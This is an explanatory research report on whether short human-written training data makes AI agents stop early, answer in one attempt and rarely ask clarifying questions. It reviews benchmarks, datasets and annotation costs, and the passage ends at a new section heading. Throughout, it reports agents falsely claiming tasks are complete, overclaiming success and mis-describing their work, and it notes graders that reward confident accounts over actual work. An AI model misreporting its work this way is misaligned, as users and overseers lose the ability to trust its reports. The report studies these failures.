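# Does short-task training data explain why AI agents stop early, answer in one go and rarely ask questions?

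## The hypothesis and the behaviours it is meant to explain

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It runs a command or edits a file, reads the result, and chooses the next step, until it declares the task finished. People who use agents for software projects, literature searches and office work regularly complain that the agents declare a task finished when it is not, hand over a first attempt without revising it, and guess at an unclear request when they could ask. One explanation, the short-data hypothesis, is that the people who wrote the models' training examples did a few minutes' paid work at a time, and the models copied the habits of short tasks.

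*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an exchange from a real coding session that shows all three behaviours. A developer working on a slide presentation typed "why is slide 2 showing landscape". This could have been a question about the cause or a request to change the layout, either to landscape or away from it. The agent didn't ask which. It set the document's aspect ratio to 4:3, called the result portrait (a 4:3 slide is still wider than it is tall), and opened its reply with "Fixed". The developer then explained that the whole presentation should be 16:9 landscape. The edit had wasted time and delayed the diagnosis of whatever was wrong with slide 2. Tang and colleagues do not name the model, and their sessions run from September 2024 to April 2026, so the agent may be old. But the problem persists. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents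 that act on behalf of patients, most incomplete runs ended because the agent stopped with required work unfinished.

### How an assistant model is made

In the first stage, pretraining, developers start with a network whose connection strengths are random. They feed it text that people have written and adjust the strengths so that the network assigns a higher probability to the actual next word. They repeat this trillions of times, as Steve Newman explained in a 2023 essay, *Process vs. Product*. The resulting model continues documents well but is not yet an assistant, and it may follow a question with more questions.

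The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect demonstrations, which are worked examples by a person or another model, and train the model to reproduce them token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). For a chatbot, a demonstration is typically a request and a good answer. For an agent, it is a trajectory, the full record of the agent's steps and their results. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a typical format for agents that work by typing commands. The record starts with a task instruction, and then the agent's turns alternate with the computer's replies. In each turn, the agent writes some reasoning and then either gives one command or takes an action that ends the run. Training counts errors only on the agent's own tokens, which include the action that ends the run, so the model learns to reproduce the ending too.

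In November 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described assistants as models trained "basically by imitation on data from human labelers", but recent technical reports describe many machine-generated demonstrations. *Motif 3* (2026) describes fine-tuning data built mainly from existing public datasets, with collected and synthetic examples added. The data keeps tool-use records whole so that each one represents a complete piece of problem-solving. *Motif 3* also describes training on corrected continuations of failed runs, after a preliminary model had found the decisions that went wrong. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling several answers to each prompt from another model with public weights, then discarding, among other things, records in which the model had guessed at facts it could not know.

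In preference training, people or models compare several answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and training pushes it towards whatever a grader scores highly. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that runs tests on the agent's code. Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI laboratories, says its grades serve directly as the reward. The stages are not entirely separate. For each principle it meant to train by reinforcement learning, the Beam team added a small set of demonstrations to seed the behaviour first.

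### Harnesses and stop actions

A model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into work. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as interpreting the available information and proposing actions, and the harness as assembling what the model sees and managing the use of tools.

The harness also determines how a run can end. Usually the model ends it with a stop action, which is a particular token or tool call. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents control robots through code, the stop action is a call named "done" that carries a report and a yes-or-no claim of success. The agents in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) can end a run by declaring the task complete or by passing it to a human. A run there also ends after 80 steps, or after three replies in a row that contain only text. A clarifying question typed as ordinary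 text would count towards the three-reply limit. It is therefore worth checking whether the harness gave an agent a way to ask questions and someone to answer them before attributing its lack of questions to habit.

### The three behaviours

Premature completion means using the stop action while required work is undone and time or budget remains. An agent that runs out of steps has failed, but it has not stopped early. The undone work can be easy to miss. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a code repository and reported "Done". But the pull request that the user wanted updated followed a branch in a different repository, so it was not updated.

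A one-shot answer is a first attempt that the agent delivers as final, without checking or revising it. It may be good, and for a simple question it is what most users want. It is different from premature completion, because an agent can revise its code five times and still stop with half the job undone.

A clarifying question is a question to the user about what is wanted, before or during the work. Like Huang and colleagues, this report excludes an agent's checks on its own work or on the results of its tools. The need for clarifying questions is unlikely to go away. People tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out, so a request can have several reasonable meanings. Another developer in Tang and colleagues' collection asked "could we paginate?" and got a page that loads more items as the user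 scrolls. When the developer asked how to reach the next page, the agent replied that pagination was already in place. Agents can also ask too many questions, and Tang and colleagues found some that kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them not to.

### Four claims, in two strengths

The short-data hypothesis is easier to assess as four claims.

1. The human data is mostly minute-scale. People who write demonstrations usually work on tasks that take minutes, and seldom on tasks that take a day.
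2. Imitation carries this length over as a habit of stopping. A model that learns from short examples learns when they end along with what they contain.
3. Later training does not erase the habit. Preference training and reinforcement learning come afterwards and could in principle replace it.
4. The habit explains more of the three behaviours than rival causes do.

One claim can be false even if the other is true. Much current fine-tuning data comes from models, so the claim about human data now also requires that those models learned the habit from people and passed it on. The claim about imitation could be true even if no human data were involved. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, report that agents stop prematurely after training on only a short opening portion of each trajectory produced by a teacher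 model.

The word "short" is also ambiguous, because it can describe the time a task took or the length of the record it left. Models are trained on tokens, which don't show how long they took to write. Newman made a related point about a Google coding tool that learned from programmers' successive edits: if a programmer thought for five minutes between edits, none of that thinking appeared in the data. A paragraph that took an expert an hour and one that took a contractor two minutes can look much alike as training data. The contractor's working time matters only if it affects what is recorded, for example by leaving few steps, no abandoned drafts and no second look. Short working time is an even weaker explanation for why models rarely ask clarifying questions, because a question takes less time to write than an answer. If demonstrations teach models not to ask, the likelier reason is that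 the people writing them had a prompt to answer and nobody to ask.

The hypothesis has a stronger and a weaker version. The stronger, the ceiling version, is that models trained on short tasks never learn to sustain long work, so they can't do it even when asked. The weaker, the default version, is that these models can do longer, more careful work but don't unless prompted. The ceiling version is worth taking seriously because research on long written answers has found that fine-tuning data limits the length of a model's answers. Removing a ceiling would require new training data, whereas a sentence in the prompt might be enough to change a default.

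### Who has argued it

Nobody appears to have argued for all four claims together in print. Several writers have argued for parts.

The closest match is a LessWrong post by a writer who has worked at METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks* suggests that models do worse on long tasks because they are "probably trained on more short tasks", since short tasks are easier to make and a fixed computing budget covers more of them. The post does not discuss stopping early or asking questions. Its claim also extends to reinforcement learning, which need not involve human demonstrations, and most of the post concerns other causes, such as small errors that add up over many steps and poor time management.

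Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), in *Sweatshop data is over*, come closer to the hypothesis in what they say about data produced by people. They argue that narrow tasks done in bulk by low-paid contractors were enough to produce friendly chatbots but will not teach a model to run a large software project. In their view, sporadic work by skilled contractors will not be enough either. They recommend interactive environments in which models learn from their own attempts, rather than longer demonstrations. Mechanize, the company that published the essay, sells such environments. They also blame rewards, saying that coding tools learned mainly to pass simple tests.

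Newman's essay is relevant to one-shot answers. He argued that models are trained on finished books and working code but not on the editing and debugging behind them, and so learn little about drafting and revising. He was writing about GPT-4 and the existing text used in pretraining, and did not specifically discuss paid demonstrations. Karpathy's remark is about imitation of human labelers and does not mention task length.

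The bluntest statement of the ceiling version comes from a vendor, Firstsource, whose *Models double their attention span every four months* says that models which sustain five hours of autonomous work "need five-hour training episodes". Firstsource has a commercial interest in that conclusion, so its claim is better read as an example of the view than as evidence for it. Researchers have been more cautious. The abstract of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, calls the role of task length in training "poorly understood".

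### Rival accounts and what each predicts

Four other accounts cover some of the same ground.

- Rewards: training may pay for confident completion, since a grader that credits an agent's account of its work without checking the records, as Yang and colleagues warn, rewards the account and not the work.
- Tests: developers build and compare agents on complete, unambiguous tasks, as Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, observe of research agents, so asking or doing more than the test checks earns nothing.
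- Missing memory: on a long run the agent loses track of what remains, a problem that Weston (2025), in *Longer-Horizon Task Training*, lists among the main challenges for long tasks, alongside rewards that arrive only with the final outcome.
- Failure to notice: the agent stops because nothing it can see marks the work as unfinished, which is how Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, explain coding agents that submit faulty work once their own tests pass.

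The accounts imply different results when someone changes one factor and holds the others fixed. The predictions below follow from the logic of each account, but most proponents have not stated them explicitly.

| Account | Lengthen the demonstrations | Change the reward | Change the memory or harness | Tell the model to continue or to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short data, ceiling version | Large gain, including in what the model can do | Little gain, because the model rarely produces long, careful attempts to reward | Little gain | More activity, but little useful work and few useful questions |
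| Short data, default version | Large gain without any prompting | Small or slow gain, if later training really leaves the habit in place | Little gain, unless the harness itself sends the model back to work | Large gain at once |
| Rewards | A gain that fades as reinforcement learning goes on | Large gain | Little gain | Some gain, though the trained pull towards finishing remains |
| Tests | A gain that developers may train away again if it costs them points | A lasting gain only if the tests also give credit for the new behaviour | Little gain | Large gain, because the ability is there and merely earns no credit |
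| Missing memory | Little gain once a run outgrows what the model can see | Some gain if the model learns to keep notes | Large gain on long runs, none on short ones | The agent continues but repeats or forgets work |
| Failure to notice | Little gain, unless the demonstrations show errors coming to light | Some gain if the reward teaches better checking | Large gain from an outside check, little from more memory | Little gain from "continue"; more from being told what is wrong |

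The last column separates the two versions of the short-data hypothesis, but it does not separate the default version from the tests account, because under both, a plain instruction should work. Comparing demonstrations with rewards is more informative if a researcher changes one and keeps the other fixed. This is hard to do because longer demonstrations often come from a stronger model and may contain more checking and better recovery from mistakes, as well as more steps. An improvement after training on them could therefore support either the short-data hypothesis or the view that agents fail to notice their errors.

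A good explanation of one behaviour does not have to explain the others. Missing memory might explain why an agent declares a project finished in the tenth hour with a third of the task list untouched, but it does little to explain why an agent asked no questions after receiving a six-word message about slide 2.

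## How often agents stop with work unfinished

More than half of the runs in *BABA-Bench* ended with required work unfinished, and in most of those runs the agent had actions left. The agent acts as a patient advocate in 47 simulated cases based on real ones. In one case, a woman's walker has broken beyond repair. The agent has to find out who will pay for a new one, get a prescription reissued, arrange delivery, and schedule a follow-up about her other needs. It contacts insurers, clinics and suppliers, some of which it can reach only after another party gives it their number. A program checks the required outcomes against the state of the simulated world, so the agent gets no credit for only claiming success in its closing report.

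Each agent could take up to 150 actions per run and had a tool called "finish" for closing the case. Fourteen models, nearly all released in 2026, attempted each case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs. Of these, 1,053 missed at least one required outcome. The agent called finish in 744 of the incomplete runs (71%), reached the action limit in 219, and ended before the limit in some other way in the remaining 90. Only 3% of the runs that finished early contained no action that could change anything, so the agents had nearly always started on the work. Models differed a lot in how long they kept working. Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 46 steps per case, and all 87 of its incomplete runs ended before the limit. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs but reached every required outcome in only 8%.

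The instructions discouraged early stopping. The brief for the walker case included the instruction "Do not stop at finding equipment or starting a request", yet none of the 42 runs on that case reached every required outcome. In every case, the prompt also included the summary of a guide that warned against reporting a task complete based on a promise. Early finishes were common despite these reminders. The reminders may still have helped somewhat, but there were no runs without them for comparison.

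Reviewers who did not know the results also read the agents' closing summaries. They found 717 that clearly claimed completion, of which 233 (32%) were false. Claude Opus 5's clear claims were right 88% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5's only 30%. The first two reviewers agreed only moderately, so these figures are approximate. Even so, in at least two-thirds of the early finishes, the agent did not clearly claim to have completed the case, and many summaries listed open work alongside finished work. An agent that lists an open item and then closes the case has noticed the item, even if it doesn't know how to deal with it.

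Agents disclosed unfinished work less often in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), which gave them review tasks. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose the gap. The robot-control agents in *CodeActionBench* falsely claimed success in 15% to 34% of their failed attempts, depending on the agent. The rate of false completion claims among current agents depends heavily on the task and the model.

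### Timeouts and longer tasks

Early stopping was much less common in a test with a tight time limit. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 46 long computing tasks, such as repairing a broken program that detects extreme events in climate data. Agents worked by typing commands, usually for up to 90 minutes, and a program scored each run from 0 to 1, with partial credit. A run passed if it scored at least 0.95. The models passed 6.4% of the tasks on average, and the best, Grok 4.5, passed 28.3%. Li and colleagues report how 660 of the 732 failed runs ended. Of these, 518 (79%) ran out of time, and in 124 (19%) the agent stopped on its own.

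Much of the difference between 71% and 19% may come from how many actions or how much time the agents had. In *BABA-Bench*, the known solutions to each case took between 2 and 45 operations, and agents had 150 actions. The average run in Li and colleagues' test lasted 88.9 minutes, so most agents had little time to stop early. Their 19% is therefore weak evidence of how often the same agents would stop if they had much more time.

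In 14 of the 124 voluntary exits, the agent had already scored at least 0.75. Seven models stopped on the same legal task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Li and colleagues attribute such exits to weak self-checking. The tests that agents could see covered only simple examples, while most of the credit depended on harder, hidden ones, so agents had to look for defects that the visible tests didn't reveal. This explanation is less convincing for Kimi K2.6, whose voluntary exits had an average score of 0.11. An agent with a low score may have given up, or it may have attempted everything and got it wrong.

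In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured how the same agent performs as a task gets longer, which neither test above shows. Their benchmark, HORIZON, takes tasks that agents could already do and lengthens them, either by inserting extra steps or by joining several tasks into one. Success fell sharply once tasks passed a certain length, which differed between web browsing, computer administration, database queries and simulated robot arms. On the robot tasks, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate fell from 96% to 26% at the next length, and eventually to 4%. The other model tested was GPT-5-mini. Both date from 2025, so newer models may well handle longer tasks before their success drops.

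Wang and colleagues then had a language model sort 1,995 failures into seven types. Planning errors were the most common type for both models, at 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude's. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks lengthen, but these percentages pool tasks of different lengths, so they don't show that change. Early stopping is not one of the seven types. In one database task, the agent had to report enrolment, test results and several other statistics for a county's high schools, but it returned only the number of high-poverty schools. Wang and colleagues classed this as a planning error because the agent had not broken the request into its parts, but it is also a plain case of premature completion. HORIZON is good evidence that longer requests fail more often, but it doesn't show how much of the increase comes from stopping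 early.

### Stopping too late, and finding both errors in logs

Agents also make the opposite mistake of carrying on after the task is done. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated household robot that turns on a lamp, as asked, and then keeps moving around because it has not recognised that it is finished. The paper measures how often agents achieve the goal and how often they also end with a correct report. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B achieved the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes, but Doubao both achieved it and reported correctly in 37.1% of episodes, compared with only 17.4% for InternVL. InternVL often ran out of steps without reporting anything, whereas GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more prone to false reports. So if training gives models a habit of stopping too soon, the effect varies between models.

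Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, propose ways to detect early and late stopping in an agent's log. For early stopping, a language model extracts the conditions for finishing from the instructions and judges whether the agent's last output meets them. For late stopping, it looks for further reasoning or tool calls after the final answer. The early-stopping check can pass an agent that convincingly describes work it didn't do, and it can flag an agent that only ran out of budget. An investigator therefore also needs to know what ended the run and what state the agent left behind. Even deliberately planted failures were hard to identify. On 303 logs, the full system named the correct failure type, out of ten, between 42% and 46% of the time. A language model that read the whole log at once did so about 20% of the time.

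Model judges do particularly badly when an agent sounds confident. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five judges on conversations between agents and simulated customers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.65 at spotting false claims of success, partly because confident closing language misled them. A simple detector based on word frequencies scored 0.83. Studies that rely on a model to read the logs may therefore undercount premature completion.

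### Does the agent know that work remains?

The design of *BABA-Bench* makes it plausible that agents stopped early because they didn't notice that work remained. After every action, the software gave the agent an updated file of the facts it had found, the results of its actions and the number of actions left, so forgetting probably doesn't explain most early finishes. But the file did not list the required outcomes, so the agent had to work out for itself what remained.

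Coding agents often stop after a check that misses unfinished work. Yang and colleagues classified 110 false claims as overstated completeness, the largest subtype of overstated success in their collection. In one case, an agent was asked to replace text boxes with a drop-down list of domains. It changed one form, confirmed that the program still built, and reported that all changes were in place, but separate controls for adding and editing entries on the same page still used text boxes. Asking for a thorough check doesn't always help. A developer in Tang and colleagues' collection told an agent to recheck a task item by item, and it reported that all ten items were complete. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column.

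Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how well such checks work. In each run by ten agents on a set of command-line tasks, they found the point where the agent first had a complete solution. They rebuilt that state on a fresh machine, ran the official tests, and compared the result with the agent's own checks. The agents checked their work 99.5% of the time, but they caught only 61% of the wrong solutions and repaired only 49% of those they caught, so they fixed about three in ten wrong solutions overall. When an agent's checks found no error, its solution was correct only 52% of the time.

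This is strong evidence that agents overlook faults in their work. It is weaker evidence about undone work, because Luo and colleagues examined only runs that produced a complete solution, not those the agent abandoned halfway. All ten agents also used the same harness, which may have made them more likely to check their work. Half of the errors that agents did catch remained unrepaired, and a failure to notice errors can't explain those.

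*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed runs of one agent. In three of them, the agent noticed a discrepancy but blamed something other than its solution, such as a defect in its own testing code. In all three, the official tests later failed on the item the agent had dismissed.

### Telling a missed gap from a habit of stopping

A researcher could separate these explanations by replying to agents at the moment they try to stop. Some agents would be told only "continue", others would get a list of the missing items, and a third group would get the list with instructions for completing each item. If "continue" is enough, the agent was able to go on but stopped out of habit or because training had rewarded stopping. If the list works much better than "continue", the agent had not identified what was missing. If only the instructions work, it had not worked out how to proceed. *Correct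 Is Not Governed* (2026) describes a small test of something similar to the list, in which a supervising program names the missing evidence before the agent retries. But the test compares the supervisor with an agent that accepts its own claims of completion, so it does not show what "continue" would have achieved.

In the closest large experiment, *BABA-Bench* gave two models a complete working route at the start of each case. With the route, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached every required outcome in 97% of runs, up from 38%, and Muse Spark 1.2 did so in 98%, up from 53%. On a stricter measure, which also requires the agent to have permission and evidence for what it does, Gemini rose from 30% to 92% and Muse Spark from 44% to 97%. *BABA-Bench* concludes that the main problem for these models is finding the route. The result also counts against the ceiling version of the short-data hypothesis, at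 least for tasks of this length, because both models could carry out dozens of steps when they knew which ones to take. It doesn't count against the default version, because a detailed route is also a very explicit request to keep working.

Two further experiments on the same models fit the team's conclusion. Reducing the models' reasoning cut the share of runs that reached every outcome from 38% to 26% for Gemini and from 53% to 44% for Muse Spark. Removing delays, deadlines and misleading contacts did not raise either model's strict pass rate, so obstacles like these were probably not the main reason the agents gave up.

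However, failing to find the route explains why a case remained incomplete better than why the agent closed it. An agent that can't see the next step could use its remaining actions to look for one, as Inkling often did. Something else must determine whether a stuck agent searches or stops. It could be a habit learned from demonstrations, a reward for finishing, or a check that the agent set for itself and then passed. The route experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it prevented the agents from getting stuck.

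When Chen and colleagues told their simulated robots whether each action had worked, the robots completed more tasks, but only some models got better at reporting that they had finished. Training models to check their work seems more promising. Luo and colleagues let a smaller model work until it had a complete solution, had a stronger model check and repair it, and then trained the smaller model only on this final checking and repair. This raised the pass rates of three models by 10 to 17 percentage points and beat training on a matched set of the stronger model's full trajectories by 4 to 9 points.

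## How long the human work behind training data takes

The short-data hypothesis assumes that people spend minutes writing each training example. This is broadly right for the chat models of 2021 to 2023, where most demonstrations took between one and 15 minutes to write, according to published times and rough estimates. It is much less accurate for today's agents, because experts now often spend hours on a single item, and many of those items contain nothing for a model to imitate.

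How much of the drafting and correcting a record preserves also matters, along with the hours a person worked and the record's length. A novel that took years to write may show none of its discarded chapters, while a chat answer typed in five minutes may contain nearly everything its writer did. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early chat model, includes one of its demonstrations, a poem for remembering the first ten chemical elements. Typing the poem's 87 words takes about four minutes at 20 words a minute. The writer may have spent another half hour looking for rhymes, but the training data would contain the same ten lines.

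### Published times and pay

Few dataset papers give the time per item. The most useful exception is *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which describes an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web. Contractors researched questions in a purpose-built browser and wrote answers with references. Each of these demonstrations took about 15 minutes on average, so all 6,209 took roughly 1,550 hours. Comparing two of the model's answers took about 10 minutes. Nakano and colleagues knew that this went against the usual advice to keep labelling tasks quick and repeatable, but saw no straightforward way to split the work into much simpler pieces.

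The WebGPT data also records the contractors' searches, clicks, scrolls and quotations, so a model could learn from a search that led nowhere. The contractors wrote their answers separately after they finished browsing, so the data doesn't show how they revised them.

Simpler jobs took much less time. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), annotators took an average of 61.5 seconds to choose between two summaries, 182.5 seconds to criticise one, and 195.5 seconds to write an ideal one. These averages exclude times under 20 seconds or over seven minutes.

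*Mind2Web* (2023), a collection of recorded tasks on websites, reports what annotators were paid but not how long they took. They received $0.05 for a round of task proposals and $0.80 for each accepted task that they demonstrated. If the designers aimed to pay between $7.25 (the US federal minimum wage) and $15 an hour, they expected a demonstration to take three to seven minutes. This is only an estimate, since slower annotators would have earned less per hour.

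A fixed price per task rewards speed, which may be why Nakano and colleagues paid by the hour. Many dataset papers don't disclose pay rates. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), for example, says that the data company Scale AI sets pay according to the project, the skills required and local living costs, but gives no figure.

Working conditions can affect how carefully people work, even when the instructions are the same. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) compared internal and external annotators who wrote conversations based on supplied documents. Most external annotators said a conversation took them less than 45 minutes, while all the internal ones said it took at least 45. The external group also read fewer passages per turn on average, although the instructions emphasised reading and checking all of them. The study links this to the external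 group's more distant contact with the people who set the task. But the groups were small, the times were self-reported, and the study didn't compare models trained on the conversations.

### Estimating the time behind chat answers

For most chat demonstrations, only the length is public, so the times below are estimates based on length. They assume that a token is three-quarters of a word, that a word is six characters, and that people compose 20 words a minute and read 240. The estimates leave out research and long pauses for thought, so they are closer to minimums than averages.

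Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The contractors' answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers averaged 88 tokens, with a median of 39, which suggests two to four minutes of work per answer. For prompts the contractors made up themselves, the median answer was only 18 tokens, but this is a misleading guide to working time because each answer could be a small part of a longer job. Contractors often wrote one instruction together with several example questions and answers, which the team recombined into many training items.

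Low pay can't be the only reason for short answers, because unpaid volunteers wrote short ones too. For *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) recruited more than 13,500 volunteers, who earned points on a leaderboard. The organisers split the work into single steps, such as writing one prompt or one reply, to lose less work when volunteers dropped out. Volunteers often did outside research for their replies, but the average OpenAssistant response was still 396 characters, or about 65 words, according to *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023).

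Some early demonstrations were much longer. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 examples, 750 of which came from public websites rather than paid writers. The researchers wrote 200 answers themselves, which they called laborious, and these averaged 334 tokens. The 200 articles from wikiHow, a site of how-to guides, averaged 1,811 tokens. Volunteers write these articles and moderators check them heavily, so each one may have been revised a lot, but the model saw only the final version.

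The models also limited the length of the data. InstructGPT could handle only about 2,000 tokens at a time, and Zhou and colleagues trimmed their training texts at 2,048. These models could not have learned from a long report as a single example, even if a contractor had spent a week writing it. Contractors' working hours alone therefore probably do not explain the short records of this period.

### From writing answers to judging them

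By 2023, Meta was moving annotators from writing answers to comparing them. It stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540, after comparing 180 human answers with the fine-tuned model's and finding that the model's were often competitive. It then put more effort into preference data and collected over a million comparisons between model answers. In the demonstrations it printed, the same person wrote both the prompt and the answer, so they had no reason to ask what the prompt meant.

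Models wrote most of the answers in Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets. For the original *HelpSteer*, about 200 contractors rated answers that a model had written. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), people wrote only 5.9% of the answers. The average answer was 1,493 characters long, three times the length in the first dataset, and the team attributes the increase to stronger models. People can rate a long answer in minutes, so a short human task no longer implies a short answer in the data.

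*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 comparisons. For each one, an annotator read a conversation and two model answers, chose between them, and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. This would take about five to seven minutes, or longer if the annotator checked facts online. The dataset has no human-written answers for a model to imitate, so it could affect when a model stops only through which answers people prefer.

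A related dataset, *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), does record revision. One group of people criticised model answers and another edited them, producing 14,461 edited answers. Edited coding answers grew from 2,244 to 3,026 characters on average, probably because editors added explanations and handled more cases. Some editors followed their own opinions instead of the feedback, and their edits tended to shorten the text. The team suggests this was partly because deleting is easier than writing. A model trained on the good edits often returned the original answer unchanged. The team suspects this is because most of an edited answer is identical to the draft, so copying the draft gets most of the tokens right. Training a model on revisions may therefore not be enough to teach it to revise.

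| Source | What people did | Working time per item | Length of the record | Revision visible in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakano and colleagues | Researched and answered a question | About 15 minutes, reported | All browsing steps and an answer | False starts in the search, but no drafts |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Answered a customer's prompt | 2–4 minutes, estimated | 88 tokens on average | None |
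| Kilcher and colleagues | Wrote one reply in a conversation | 3–4 minutes plus research, estimated | 396 characters on average | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | Wrote an answer to their own prompt | About 13 minutes, estimated | 334 tokens on average | None |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Chose between two model answers | 5–7 minutes, estimated | A choice and 10–50 words | None |
| *HelpSteer3* | Edited a model answer using others' feedback | Unpublished | 1,813 characters on average after editing | One round, with the draft and the feedback |

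### Longer work in 2025 and 2026

AI companies now also pay for work that took much longer. OpenAI has asked contractors to upload real work from past and current jobs, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which summarises a WIRED report. Contractors pair the original request, such as an instruction from a manager, with the finished file, and OpenAI prefers complex, time-intensive examples. A spreadsheet might represent a week's work, but as training data it is still a request followed by a finished product, like Meta's poem.

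Recordings of people using computers preserve more of the process. Scale AI's sales catalogue, *Frontier Training Data. Ready Today*, offers step-by-step recordings of professionals using office software, tasks that require 50 to 100 tool calls each, and a dataset for teaching agents to ask a clarifying question before acting. The catalogue shows only what Scale AI offers for sale, not how long the work took or which laboratories have bought the data.

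The bigger change is the growth of training environments, for which people write a task and a grader but no demonstration. Barber and Denain, who gathered information from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe a copy of Excel in which the model has to build a table of revenue by region. The grader compares the result with a reference solution. Someone could spend a day preparing this task without recording any steps for a model to copy.

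Companies that used to sell mainly human labels, such as Surge and Mercor, now sell environments as well. Barber and Denain's sources say a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000. If half of the usual price pays for an expert's time at $100 an hour, a task takes one to ten hours to create. The one-half share is a guess, since sellers also have to cover quality checks, computing and profit.

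OpenAI's Stagecraft project involves similar work. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026) reports that 3,000 to 4,000 specialists earn at least $50 an hour for designing simulations of their jobs. They invent a persona, define the goals and expected work products, and write the prompts. Each submission goes through three reviews.

The transcripts that models produce in environments are far longer than early chat answers. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, put the average transcript for a frontier task at around 100,000 tokens, over 1,000 times the length of InstructGPT's average answer to a customer. They expected half a million tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens and 64 attempts per task, a task of that length would cost $480 in computing per training run, or $2,400 if a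 laboratory used it in five runs. They argued that laboratories would therefore start paying a few thousand dollars per task, and that experts would spend months building tasks. Their company, Mechanize, would profit from such spending. The prices that Barber and Denain later reported are mostly lower, but still far above the $0.80 paid for demonstrations in 2023.

OpenAI trained its ChatGPT agent largely in this way. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, team members say they give the model tools and graded tasks and let it work out which tool to use when. The article contrasts this with collecting thousands of human demonstrations of mouse clicks and keystrokes. But team member Issa Fulford says the model must already manage basic versions of a task before reinforcement learning starts. She doesn't say how it learns to do this, so human demonstrations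 may still have a role at that stage.

Laboratories still use imitation alongside reinforcement learning. They fine-tune models on successful runs from environments, including runs that a person has verified, called "gold trajectories". One of Barber and Denain's sources said that laboratories behind the frontier rely more on this fine-tuning because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, reports that laboratories also feed records of earlier runs into later training. This could pass on a habit of stopping early unless graders and filters remove the runs that ended too soon.

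### How far the premise holds

The claim that the human work takes only minutes fits the demonstrations behind InstructGPT and OpenAssistant well. It fits early chat data as a whole less well, because *LIMA* drew mostly on public websites and WebGPT's contractors spent 15 minutes on each question. For current agents, the claim is false if it means that AI companies buy only a few minutes of work at a time. It could still be true of the human demonstrations that remain in the agents' training data, but nobody outside the companies can check.

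The laboratories don't publish what share of their fine-tuning data people wrote, how long those examples are, or how much old chat data they reuse for new models. *HelpSteer2* notes that Meta disclosed using 10 million samples for fine-tuning and preference modelling for Llama 3, but gave no further details. Suppliers also know little about how laboratories use their products. When Barber and Denain asked the founder of an environment company whether customers used its products for gold trajectories or reinforcement learning, the founder said that this would be "pretty hard to answer". Another source worried that contractors were secretly using language models to do their work, which would mean that models produced some of the supposedly human data.

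Training environments may also favour short tasks, for reasons unrelated to contractors' hours. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that laboratories need tasks which a model can attempt thousands of times from the same starting point. Fixing a bug in a copied code repository meets that condition, but building a business or winning a court case does not. The essay also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that models may do worse when they have to handle longer contexts than they were trained on. It suggests that training on short tasks may therefore not prepare models for long ones, but concedes that this may read too much into his remark. If the suggestion is right, today's agents could be poorly prepared for long tasks even if each of their training tasks took an expert a month to build.

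## How imitation teaches a model when to stop

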